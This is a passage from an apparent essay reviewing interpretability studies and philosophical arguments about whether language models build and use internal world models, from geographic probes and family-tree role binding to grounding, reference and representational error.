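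A high $R^2$ also requires little knowledge of geography. Someone who knew only each place's country, and guessed the average position of places in that country, would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true values was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with about 0.05 for GloVe.

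However, this understates what Llama-2 contains. Nearly all the variation in the data is between countries, so a probe gains little from ordering places correctly within a country. Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that a place's country could linearly predict, then fitted a new probe. Its overall $R^2$ was about 0, but its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what simple word vectors could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has a rough map within countries, and simple word vectors can't account for most of it, though richer statistics might explain more.

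Every representation failed when Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the Wikipedia vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. Without the Americas, the training data include very few places far west of Greenwich, so the probe has to extrapolate. If the activations follow waves, as Karkada and colleagues predict, a weighted sum that approximates a straight line over one part of the world can bend away from it elsewhere. The failure is therefore good evidence against a flat map with a constant scale, but a curved map would fail in the same way. The language models did better when a period of history was left out. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while simple word vectors scored below zero.

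Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. The study didn't test causal effects, and its largest model, Llama-2-7B, is small and old by the standards of 2026. The comparison also favours the Wikipedia vectors in one respect, because Barenholtz supplied the right article for each name, whereas a language model has to work out which London a text refers to. But averaging word vectors ignores word order, so it probably understates what word statistics can do.

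### Explained away, or explained?

On one reading, these results show that the model stores only associations between words, and their match with the Earth is a side effect. Karkada and colleagues found that the curve formed by the Wikipedia vectors for years has kinks around the two world wars, because so many articles discuss them. Years are evenly spaced in time, so the vectors follow the text where the two differ.

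On the other reading, word statistics are how the structure of the world gets into the model. "Ski" and "December" occur together because winter is cold, and a network that compresses thousands of such counts into a circle has recovered the hidden variable that produced them. A rat also learns its map from correlations among what it senses as it moves, and people generally still consider it a map.

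The second reading is right that where a structure comes from doesn't determine what it does. But static vectors also show that decodability is not enough. Their coordinates are nearly as decodable as those of some language models, yet only the researcher's probe uses them. A language model's later layers could use its coordinates, though whether they would be using a match with the Earth or with the text depends partly on what makes the structure represent one rather than the other.

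So far there are only hints of such use. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) edited activations while models did arithmetic with months, days and clock times. Edits aimed at the input had more effect in earlier layers, and edits aimed at the answer in later ones. But edits that changed only the angle of the input's activations did very little, which casts some doubt on the idea that models simply rotate a point around the circle of months. The preliminary results on geography in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) are less encouraging. When the experiment disrupted the number in prompts that state a distance from a named place, the model seemed to respond to the word "near" instead.

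Experiments with artificial worlds allow cleaner tests. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained transformers on seven geometric tasks. Coordinates were linearly decodable after training on most of them, but the shape of the internal map depended on the task. A successful probe therefore doesn't show which distances a network can use. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examined transformers that predict a walker's next step on a grid. Some positions give the same probabilities for the next step but different probabilities for later steps, so the best predictor has to distinguish them. The transformers did so, and the walker's coordinates accounted for almost all of the representation at one stage of processing. A network that predicts only the next item can therefore need to represent more than that item's statistics.

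For real geography, researchers could start with places that are often mentioned together but are far apart. People often mention French Guiana together with France, although it borders Brazil. If a model's activations put it near Brazil while static word vectors put it near France, simple co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation. Richer statistics could still fully explain the result, because many texts give French Guiana's location explicitly.

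An intervention would be more decisive. Researchers could ask a model which of two French cities is further north, then change the activations for Lille so that its decoded latitude falls below Marseille's, without changing anything that marks it as French. A model that compares latitudes should now put Lille south of Marseille, Paris and Lyon. If it has only stored separate facts about pairs of cities, or a general association between Lille and the north, its new answers should not follow such a consistent order. Researchers could also use Barenholtz's method of splitting the activations to edit only the part that static word vectors can predict, then only the rest, and see which edit changes the answers. If only the first edit does, the word-statistics reading would be much stronger. If the second changes them in the order that the edited latitudes predict, the model is using a map that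 static word vectors don't contain.

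## Do language models use structures they build from a prompt?

A model that places Lille north of Marseille might have learned this from any of thousands of texts. Researchers can rule out stored associations by inventing facts and giving them only in the prompt. If a prompt says that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol, the model cannot have learned from its training data whether this Alice is this Carol's grandmother. To answer, it must use something it put together while reading the prompt.

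### Two statements about three people

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with about 0.6 to 70 billion weights. Each prompt stated two relationships among three things and asked about a third relationship that followed from them. The 14 tasks covered family trees, orderings such as oldest to youngest or north to south, genes that activate or repress one another, and equivalence between statements.

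Models with more than about ten billion weights usually answered correctly, and they did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced familiar names. Associations with particular names therefore can't explain their success. But a model could still succeed by storing the words in order and working out what they imply only when it reaches the question, so the researchers had to examine the models' internals.

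### Replacing Beth with Eve

They recorded the activations at every layer for the two statements about Alice, Beth and Carol, and for a second prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." Then they built a "mosaic" by replacing the activations at the first mention of Beth with those at the first mention of Eve. They held the mosaic fixed and asked the model questions about it.

The experiment separates two hypotheses. A model might store a relationship as an attribute of a person, so that Eve's activations contain "has mother Daisy". Moving those activations should then make the model name Daisy as Eve's mother. Or the model might keep an abstract structure with a role for each person, and use the activations at a name only to track who fills which role. In that case, moving Eve's activations should put her in Beth's role, and the model should name Alice as her mother.

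Gemma 3 27B answered "Alice" and gave almost no extra probability to "Daisy". It also named Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second statement still mentioned Beth. When asked for Alice's daughter, it split its probability between Beth and Eve, as we would expect if both names now filled the same role. Qin and colleagues ran 50 trials with fresh names for each combination of model and task, and found similar patterns wherever the model could do the task.

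A model that stored only the words in order would have interpreted the mosaic as "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which gives Eve no daughter. In two further experiments, the researchers swapped the signals that mark where Alice and Beth appear in the prompt, and the answers barely changed.

A role here probably contains little information. The model computes the activations at the first "Beth" before it reads that Beth has a daughter, so they can't contain "mother of Carol". They may contain only a label, such as "the second person mentioned", to which the activations for "has daughter Carol" later refer. The position experiments don't rule out such a label, because Beth remains the second person mentioned wherever the prompt begins.

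### Adding a name to a role

Names and roles seem to combine by simple addition. If $a(n,s)$ is the list of activations for name $n$ in role $s$, then

$$a(n,s) \approx p(n) + q(s),$$

where $p$ depends only on the name and $q$ only on the role. To test this, Qin and colleagues recorded Daisy in the last role and in the first, and subtracted:

$$a(\text{Daisy},\text{last}) - a(\text{Daisy},\text{first}) \approx q(\text{last}) - q(\text{first}).$$

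Daisy's name cancels out in the difference. Adding the difference to Alice's activations should put Alice in the last role, and subtracting it from Carol's should put Carol in the first. The models mostly answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles. A vector computed from one person had the same kind of effect on two others, which is good evidence that the models are systematically sensitive to roles. The method worked less well in some ordering tasks, perhaps because later tokens still contained copies of the original roles.

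### Links or coordinates

The model could store the family as two links and combine them when someone asks a question. Or it could add up the links as it reads, giving each person a position in a shared coordinate system. Carol's activations would then already encode that she is two generations below Alice.

To find out, the researchers used a second prompt that differed only in its first statement: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." This makes Carol Alice's sister. They copied the activations for the last part, "has daughter Carol", into the original prompt. If the activations contain only the link from Beth to Carol, they are the same in both prompts, and Carol should still be Alice's granddaughter. If they contain Carol's position, she should become Alice's sister. The models generally treated her as the granddaughter, so they seem to rely mainly on links.

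There were exceptions, mostly in the family trees. When the researchers copied activations in the opposite direction, only some of Gemma's answers about Alice and Carol followed the copied activations. Its answer about whether Beth was Carol's mother also got worse, although the correct answer was the same for both prompts. Some information about positions is apparently present too, and it is unclear why a model uses it for one question and not another.

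### A false memory in one direction

Each position in a transformer produces keys, which determine where later positions retrieve information from, and values, which are the information they retrieve. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that uses roles must go from Beth's name to her role, then to her mother's role, and then to her mother's name. It should therefore need names in the keys first and in the values later.

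The researchers tested this by replacing selected keys and values with averages over many prompts with different names. The models still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones, but not when they remained only in the values of earlier layers and the keys of later ones. In Gemma, about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, were enough for correct answers. The model sometimes also answered correctly with only the other keys and values, so it evidently stores extra copies of the information.

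Editing a few of these values implanted a "false memory". When the values for Alice's role carried Daisy's name, the model named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter. A paper map can't contain a contradiction like this, because moving a town changes the distance both to and from every other town.

### Do linked pairs form a map?

Passengers can plan a journey by following the links on a diagram of an underground railway, even though it omits distances and often distorts directions. Similarly, a structural correspondence doesn't require coordinates. Here, a "has daughter" link between two roles matches motherhood between two people.

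The links also let a system work out relationships without a stored answer for each pair. Ten women in a single line of descent form 45 pairs, but a system that can combine links needs only the nine between mothers and daughters. Qin and colleagues showed that models combine two links, and that changing a role or a link changes the answers as predicted. A structure that doesn't fit the family in the prompt will therefore produce wrong answers about that family. The standard for exploitation requires that a system be sensitive to relations and that its success depend on the match between the structure and what it represents. This evidence meets both parts better than anything researchers have found for stored geography.

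But the map is very small. It includes only three people, so the experiments can't show whether a model could follow nine links, which might take more layers than the model has. They also trace how names attach to roles in more detail than how roles attach to one another, and they cover only a fixed situation, not what would happen if something changed.

### Foraging and shortest paths

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to find out which kinds of experience produce a map. They used 4×4 grids whose squares had two-letter names. The names changed with every sequence, so each network had to work out the layout from the prompt. A "foraging" network learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. Two others learned to give the shortest route between two squares after reading a walk through the grid.

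A linear probe on the foraging network recovered the squares' coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.93 by the eighth of 12 layers. To find where the network stopped relying on the list of moves, the researchers set the activations for all earlier direction words to zero at one layer at a time and tested whether it could still complete a loop. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% from the eighth layer on. In the shortest-path networks, accuracy rose only gradually as the intervention moved to later layers, and the networks depended on the direction words throughout.

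The foraging network also predicted 98.3% of steps correctly on 5×5 grids, which were not in its training data. A network trained on shortest paths found only 3.6% of routes between opposite edges of such grids. Further training with random walks as context raised that share to 78%, but the network still depended on the direction words.

The best evidence of sensitivity to relations comes from another test, in which the researchers took the first layer's output for a direction word in one prompt and inserted it into another. In 97.4% of trials, the foraging network then moved in the inserted direction from its current square. A direction therefore has the same kind of effect from many starting points, which is evidence about how actions change states as well as about current states.

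The evidence that the network uses the coordinates is weaker. Erasing the direction words shows that later layers no longer need them, but the network might have stored links between neighbouring squares instead of coordinates. Baumgartner and colleagues did not distort the coordinates and check whether the network then made the matching mistakes, so they did not test whether it depends on the coordinates matching the grid. We also cannot attribute the whole difference between the networks to random walks, because their tasks differed and only the foraging network learned to predict the walk itself. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, recurrent networks, an older design, had no separate set of coordinates but predicted a walker's next step as well as transformers did. A network can therefore succeed at such a task without an explicit map.

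In a larger study, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a similar contrast for a map stored during training. They examined networks from the Harvard and MIT project on directions in Manhattan. In a network trained on random walks, they could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 17.1% in a network of the same size trained on noisy shortest paths. They also changed the position encoded in the first network to a different intersection next to the destination. The network's next move was right for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the edit used a random intersection and none without an edit. Such an edit is much better evidence than erasure that the network uses the encoded position, because it tests for a specific new move.

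### Steering "left of"

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the activations of Llama 3.2 3B that represent spatial relations. Their prompts were sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because each sentence names it.

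They then added a vector for a chosen relation to the activations just before the model stated where the object was. An answer counted as a success if it contained the right word.

| Relation added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall rate was 74.3%, but the vector for "left" may only make the word "left" more likely. If the vector moved the cup in an internal layout, the model should also answer, when asked where the table is, that it is now to the right of the cup. Tehenan and colleagues didn't ask such questions, and they report no comparison with random vectors.

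The evidence for a shared geometry is also weaker than it looks. The sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 with the vector for "diagonally above and to the right". Projecting the vectors onto two dimensions raised the similarity to 0.99, but it also discarded most of the ways they could differ. The study shows that certain vectors affect which word the model chooses, but not that the model is sensitive to relations among positions or that its success depends on a match with the described scene.

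### Codes that fade before the answer

Results on harder tasks are less clear. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in English, Chinese and Arabic. The models had to work out where one object was relative to another, which way someone faced after several turns, or where a series of moves ended. Each question had four options, and the models answered with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

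| English task | Accuracy, Qwen | Best probe $R^2$, Qwen | Accuracy, Llama | Best probe $R^2$, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Direction faced | 28% | about 0 | 2% | about 0 |
| Final position | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

The positions were only partly decodable, and the decoding scores peaked in the middle layers before falling sharply. An and colleagues describe the codes as transient. Losing them may do no harm, because the model no longer needs a position after using it to choose between four letters. The contrast between the two models is more informative. Positions were equally decodable in both, but Llama's accuracy was far below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it often failed to give a valid letter.

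In the task with a series of moves, the researchers replaced Qwen's activations with those from a prompt with one move changed. The output shifted towards the altered route, most strongly when they replaced activations in layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the last layers. Removing features that tracked position lowered accuracy by 14.5%, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference. This is reasonable evidence that the model uses information about position. But neither test targets relations between states, and the second doesn't predict specific errors.

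The paper also reports a 29% fall for the task about directions. This is presumably a relative fall, since accuracy was at most 28% beforehand. A fall from 28% to about 20% would be weak evidence about a model that was already close to guessing. Features that mattered for one task overlapped by only 12 to 18% with those for another. This suggests that the model has no general-purpose map, although the researchers fitted the features separately for each task.

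### Grids that models build but hardly use

In the family trees, models used a structure that didn't look much like a map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite, a map-like structure that models struggled to use. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid, or to points on a line, and gave four open models long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the previous one on the grid or line. The distances between the words' activations came to match the distances between their positions.

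The models could continue such a walk immediately, but they did much worse when the walk was part of a user's message and the next word had to come in a separate reply. Their activations matched the grid equally well in both cases. In another test, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and asked the model to apply it to a new word. The best accuracy on a 4×4 grid was about 40%, well above chance for 16 words. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule itself explains only part of the failure. The activations for words in the examples also matched the grid less well than those for the same words in the walk.

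Lepori and colleagues call such structures largely "inert". They didn't edit the activations, so the 40% may reflect some use of the grid or a different strategy. Four models from 2025 that write out their reasoning, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models among them solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates.

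The different prompts may explain the contrast with the family trees. A sentence such as "Alice has daughter Beth" states a link outright, whereas a walk only shows which words tend to appear side by side. A model that mixes each word's activations with those of its neighbours would produce a rough grid even if nothing later used it, so the grid could be just a summary statistic of the prompt.

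## What is a structure inside a trained network about?

Warsaw, unlike the family in a prompt about Alice and Beth, exists outside any text. A structure that a language model uses to answer "What is the capital of Poland?" could therefore match the political relation between countries and capitals, the pattern in which people write the names of countries and capitals, or the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text. These three usually agree, because most writers know the capital and write what they know. When they agree, a structure that matches one well also matches the others well, so the match doesn't determine which one the structure is about.

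Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind*, accept that structure alone leaves reference unsettled in this way. Ordinary interventions don't settle it either. Editing the activations so that the model answers "Kraków" shows that the model uses the structure, but the edited structure now differs from the politics, the text and the writers' beliefs, so the edit doesn't show which of the three the structure is about.

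### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the signal with the fruit. If the islander invents a catapult and asks about it, Bender and Koller expect that the octopus would not understand the question.

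Søgaard (2025) defends a structural reply in *Do Language Models Have Semantics*. Even if we can't tell what any single signal stands for on its own, the relations among many signals may be distinctive enough to match each signal to a thing. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the geometry of word vectors from two languages, without using any known translations. Others have found linear mappings between language models' vectors and those of networks trained on images. Søgaard calls this weak referential semantics, because it links words to another representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

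This is a good answer to the claim that text contains no clue about what its words stand for. But English and German texts have similar statistics because people write about similar things in both languages, so two sets of vectors could line up even if each network recorded only statistics. Søgaard agrees that the match must also explain the model's success, and cites studies in which models do better on tasks when their structure is closer to that of other languages or of knowledge bases. A model that is closer to a knowledge base is probably also closer to the statistics of well-informed text, so these studies don't show which match explains the better performance.

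Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they point out that it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists infer microscopic causes from what they can see. This makes it hard to claim that learning about the world from text is impossible, though it doesn't show that any particular network does so.

### Warsaw after the capital moves

Williams uses a system's task to identify what a structure inside it represents. On Shea's account of use, a structure represents whatever it has to match for the system to succeed, so we need to know what counts as success for a language model. Success could mean answering factual questions or predicting likely tokens.

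Whether an answer is correct can depend on which of the two descriptions we use. Suppose Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it also outputs "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still correct if its task is to predict what people write.

Williams chooses between such descriptions by asking which outcomes helped to establish the system's behaviour. A frog snaps at small black flying things, and the habit survived because those things were usually flies, which feed the frog, so catching a fly is a success and catching a pellet is a failure. For a language model, the corresponding history is its training.

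During pretraining, each adjustment depends on the difference between the model's prediction and the token that came next. If the text is false, training pushes the model towards the falsehood, so the standard of success is probable text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. When people prefer an answer because it is true, its truth helps cause the model's later behaviour. Williams concludes that feedback can therefore set a standard of truth, under which the answer "Warsaw" would become a mistake as soon as Poland moved its capital.

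### Separating true capitals from word counts

Knowing a model's task doesn't reveal how the model performs it. A pretrained model might use the true capitals as a step towards predicting text, or it might rely directly on associations between names. Williams's proposed test for separating the world from word statistics could distinguish these two possibilities.

Researchers would adjust the geometry of the activations at some layer in two ways. One would relate Australia to Canberra as France is related to Paris, and the other would pair Australia with Sydney, as the word counts probably do. If the model relies on the true capitals, then at some layer the first adjustment should improve its performance more than the second. Weakening the match with the true capitals should also do more harm than weakening the match with the counts.

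The researchers would have to score the results by the right standard. A model with only pretraining improves when it gives more probability to what people write, while a model trained on human feedback improves when it gives more true answers. Williams therefore criticizes the experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved cities away from their coordinates. They scored GPT-Neo on whether it named the right country, even though it had no training on human feedback. They also didn't compare the coordinates with a rival structure such as word counts.

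The proposed experiment is a clear improvement, but it would rule out only the simplest kind of word statistics. Even if "Australia" appears most often with "Sydney", people who write "The capital of Australia is" usually continue with "Canberra". The first adjustment could help because it matches the statistics of sentences about capitals.

The beliefs of writers are a further rival, as these two cases show.

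| Country | True capital | Capital according to most writers | City probably named most often with the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
| Poland, soon after the imagined move | Kraków | Warsaw | Warsaw |

The Australia example distinguishes word counts from the other two candidates, but not the truth from what writers believe. For that, researchers need cases like the imagined Poland example, where most writers are wrong. Widespread misconceptions would be suitable if a minority of the training texts correct them, since a model could then have learned the truth even though it appears less often than the misconception.

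### Does training history settle the target?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also give training history a central role. They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding":

- referential grounding, which connects a representation to things in the world
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to perception and movement
- relational grounding, which connects it to other words or representations
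- communicative grounding, which speakers establish by coordinating what they mean
- epistemic grounding, which connects it to a store of knowledge

They argue that only the first kind answers the question of how a text-trained network's states could be about the world.

They hold that for a model's states to be about the world, the states need suitable causal links to it and must have been selected for carrying information about it. The training texts supply the causal links, because coconuts, for example, caused people to write about coconuts. Human feedback can supply the selection. Cameras and robot bodies are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, because a text-only model can have the right history and a model trained on images can lack it. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also allow that some models achieve referential grounding in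 limited domains without human feedback. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

Williams reaches a similar conclusion about feedback but relies on structure instead of causal links. He sees a problem with causal links because people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or still to come, so the word "coconut" in a message is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby.

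Both accounts depend on what the feedback rewards. A fly feeds a frog whatever anyone believes about flies, but people reward a model's true answer only if they recognise it as true. If they share a misconception, the model will do better by repeating it. The standard may therefore be truth on topics they check and plausibility on topics they don't. Ruyant proposes another standard. He argues that a language model as a whole represents a class of "appropriate" text, which its makers construct by filtering the training data and by fine-tuning. For example, they remove insults and text that looks too unlike trusted sources such as Wikipedia. He asks what users can learn from the whole model, but a structure inside it could also have been selected for producing appropriate answers, which are often but not always true.

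Søgaard objects that if reference depends on a model's history, identical models can differ in what they refer to. Suppose a pretrained model already answers so well that human feedback changes none of its weights. The files saved before and after feedback are then identical, but if only feedback can connect a model to the world, only the second refers to anything outside text. If people copied both files and shared them online, eventually nobody could tell which copies refer to the world, which Søgaard considers absurd.

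A defender could reply that a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history. This is a reasonable reply about what should count as a mistake, since standards often depend on where a thing came from. But the difference in history can't help us predict what either copy of the network will do. And if the target depends on history, researchers can't identify it from the activations alone.

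### Which differences a text predictor needs

Even if pretraining rewards a model only for producing probable text, the model might represent the world as a means to that end. Millière and Buckner report the worry that token prediction is the wrong kind of objective for giving internal states a function that concerns the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Søgaard adds that models can't memorise all their training data, so they have to find a more efficient way to guess.

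Williams's example is a model that has to write in the style of someone who is bad at geography. The model could start from the true capital and then choose a different city. Researchers could test whether it does by editing the model so that it treats Perth as Australia's capital. If it does, the edited model should answer "Perth" when asked directly, but become less likely to say "Perth" when it writes as someone who always gets capitals wrong. A model that had only stored typical wrong answers wouldn't change this way.

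In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) proved exactly which differences in the world matter to an ideal text predictor. The theorem compares ways of grouping possible states of the world. For each grouping, a predictor receives only the current state's group and the text so far, and makes the best possible prediction from them.

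Suppose it rains on an islander's island half the time, and the octopus can tell from earlier messages whether it is raining. After "I'm going out, so I'll take my", the islander writes "umbrella" 90% of the time and "hat" 10% of the time in the rain, and the reverse in dry weather. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are these two sets of probabilities and $H$ is entropy, the cost of treating rain and dry weather as the same is

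$$H\left(\frac{P_1+P_2}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P_1)+H(P_2)}{2} = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

each time this sentence comes up. The octopus therefore has a reason to keep rain and dry weather apart, although it has never seen either. If the islander would write exactly the same messages whether the pebbles on the beach were red or grey, ignoring their colour costs nothing.

By the theorem, merging states adds nothing to a predictor's average loss if and only if the merged states give the same next-token probabilities in practically every context that occurs in training. The simplest ideal predictor merges all such states. If a difference matters only in rare contexts, ignoring it adds little to the average loss, and Dalla Riva shows that pressure towards simpler encodings tends to remove such differences first. New training tasks can make further distinctions useful. In the Warsaw case, if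 no text reflects the move, a text predictor predicts no better by distinguishing a Poland whose capital has moved from one whose capital hasn't. Training on feedback from people who know about the move would make that distinction useful.

This explains why a text predictor would track some facts about the world, but it doesn't make those facts the target. The theorem counts two states of the world as different only if they lead to different text, so an ideal predictor needs exactly the same distinctions among states of the world as among patterns of text. Dalla Riva also uses "representation" to mean which states lead to different predictions, so the theorem doesn't require the activations to mirror any relation among the states. The experiments used small transformers and translated books, with languages as the states of the world. They confirm the mathematics, but a book's language is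 already a feature of its text, so they don't separate tracking the world from tracking text.

### A map of uncertainty

A predictor often can't tell which state the world is in, so the structure it needs may match an ideal observer's uncertainty better than it matches the world. Goldstein and Levinstein describe 2024 experiments in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. These systems move among hidden states with fixed probabilities and produce visible signals along the way.

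A simple example is a machine on the telegraph cable that repeats three steps forever. It sends a dot, then a dash, and then tosses a coin to choose between a dot and a dash. An octopus that starts listening at a random moment doesn't know which step comes next. Let $b(s)$ be the probability it gives to step $s$. After it hears a signal $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each step $s'$:

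$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\,P(x \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s)}{\sum_s b(s)\,P(x \mid s)}$$

Here $P(x \mid s)$ is the probability that step $s$ produces the signal, and $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that $s'$ follows $s$. The table gives the results for an ideal listener.

| Signals so far | Next step is "dot" | Next step is "dash" | Next step is "coin" | Chance that the next signal is a dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
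| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Dot | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Dash | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Dash, dot | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Dot, dash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each row is a set of beliefs, which we can draw as a point in a triangle with one corner for each step. "Dot, dash" is at the "coin" corner, because no other position in the cycle could have produced those two signals. "Dash, dot" is halfway between the "dot" and "dash" corners.

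Shai and colleagues found that the networks' activations were arranged like the beliefs of an ideal predictor, even for systems whose beliefs form a complicated fractal. The activations also contained more than the probabilities for the next token. In the example, the last two rows give the same chance that the next signal is a dot, but different chances for the signal after that. That later signal is certain to be a dot after "dot, dash", because the dot step always follows the coin toss, but has only a 25% chance of being a dot after "dash, dot".

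Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that transformers can form hypotheses about hidden causes from their effects alone. It does show that a network trained to predict tokens can organise its activations around something that never appears in its input. But the arrangement could be about more than one thing. We could read a point in the triangle as a claim about the machine, giving the odds for its next step, or as a summary of which signals are likely to follow, since in this example each set of beliefs implies different probabilities for future signals. If a clerk following the same three steps replaced the machine, the signals and the activations would have the same patterns.

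Further training could favour one reading. Suppose developers rewarded the network for naming the machine's next step and checked its answers against the machine. By Williams's standard, a structure the network used for this task would have the machine as its target. Whether the structure was accurate would still depend on what it represents about the machine. After "dash, dot", the machine is about to take one definite step, but the activations are halfway between two. Their position is inaccurate if it is supposed to show which step comes next, but exactly right if it is supposed to give the odds.

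## How can a network's internal model be wrong?

Like the activations that track the telegraph machine, any structure can be wrong about one thing but right about another. A map of Paris that shows a nonexistent bridge is wrong about Paris, but it perfectly matches a possible city that has the bridge. If a structure represented whatever it matched, the map would represent that other city and contain no mistake.

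A theory of representation has to allow for mistakes because we use mistaken representations to explain failures. For example, a driver following a map of Paris ends up at the riverbank because the map is wrong. Theories that define representation by its causes have trouble accounting for such mistakes. Suppose a mental symbol represents whatever causes it, and a horse causes someone to think "cow". Horses are now among the symbol's causes, so the symbol seems to mean "cow or horse", and the thought counts as correct.

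### Content and target

*Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (Cummins 1996) builds a theory of representation around error. One example is a chess program that looks a few moves ahead. It has to represent the position those moves would lead to, but it represents a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the move it was evaluating. The error is that the program used a perfectly accurate representation of the stalemate when it should have represented the other position.

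Content and target can mismatch in this way only because different things determine them. Here the content comes from the board's structure, while the target depends on the job of the part of the program that builds the board. For example, programmers might call a variable "current position" because the program treats whatever the variable holds as the current position.

We could also ask how accurate a map is instead of whether it is correct. Cummins recommends this in *More about Error*, a chapter of the same book, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also treat the match between a rat's map and a maze as a matter of degree. But accuracy still requires a target, because the same map can be 90% accurate about one city and 60% accurate about another.

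Suppose a railway line runs from Ash to Birch to Cedar. A network's internal map includes both links but adds a false one directly from Ash to Cedar. The map is right about two of the three pairs of stations. It would perfectly match a loop, and is wrong only because its target is the real line. The false link causes no error on a journey from Ash to Birch, but it makes the network count one stop instead of two from Ash to Cedar. If Birch closes, the network will also wrongly predict that trains can still get from Ash to Cedar.

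Cummins therefore separates how inaccurate a representation is from how much the inaccuracy matters. A field mouse loses a little time if it mistakes a crow for a hawk, but it may die if it mistakes a hawk for a crow. A fast system that raises many false alarms can serve the mouse better than a slower, more accurate one, so success is only an indirect guide to accuracy.

### Four explanations of a wrong answer

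If a network outputs that Cedar is one stop from Ash, it may be using a false map, failing to use an accurate one, or working without a map. It may also have an accurate map of something else. For example, if it was trained on announcements from express trains, which don't stop at Birch between them, a link from Ash to Cedar would accurately show where those trains stop.

| Explanation | What a probe finds | The network's mistakes | Effect of editing the structure |
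|---|---|---|---|
| It uses a false model | The false link | Answers to different questions all fit the false link | Removing the link corrects them together |
| It ignores an accurate model | The true line | Answers don't fit the decoded line | Little or none |
| It has no model | Nothing that works on new items | No single map fits the answers | No edit changes related answers together |
| It has an accurate model of a different target | The extra link | Answers fit the other target, such as the express service | Same as for a false model |

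A false map of the track and an accurate map of the express service could have the same activations and produce the same answers. Researchers could tell them apart by looking at many lines. If the extra links between stations appear exactly where express trains run, the express service explains them better than repeated mistakes about the track. Whether the links count as errors then depends on what determines the map's target, which may include what training rewarded.

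Researchers have deliberately created false models by editing networks' internal representations of Othello boards and by implanting false memories, and the networks' outputs then matched the edits. Mistakes that networks make without these interventions are harder to classify.

### Taxi routes without a coherent map

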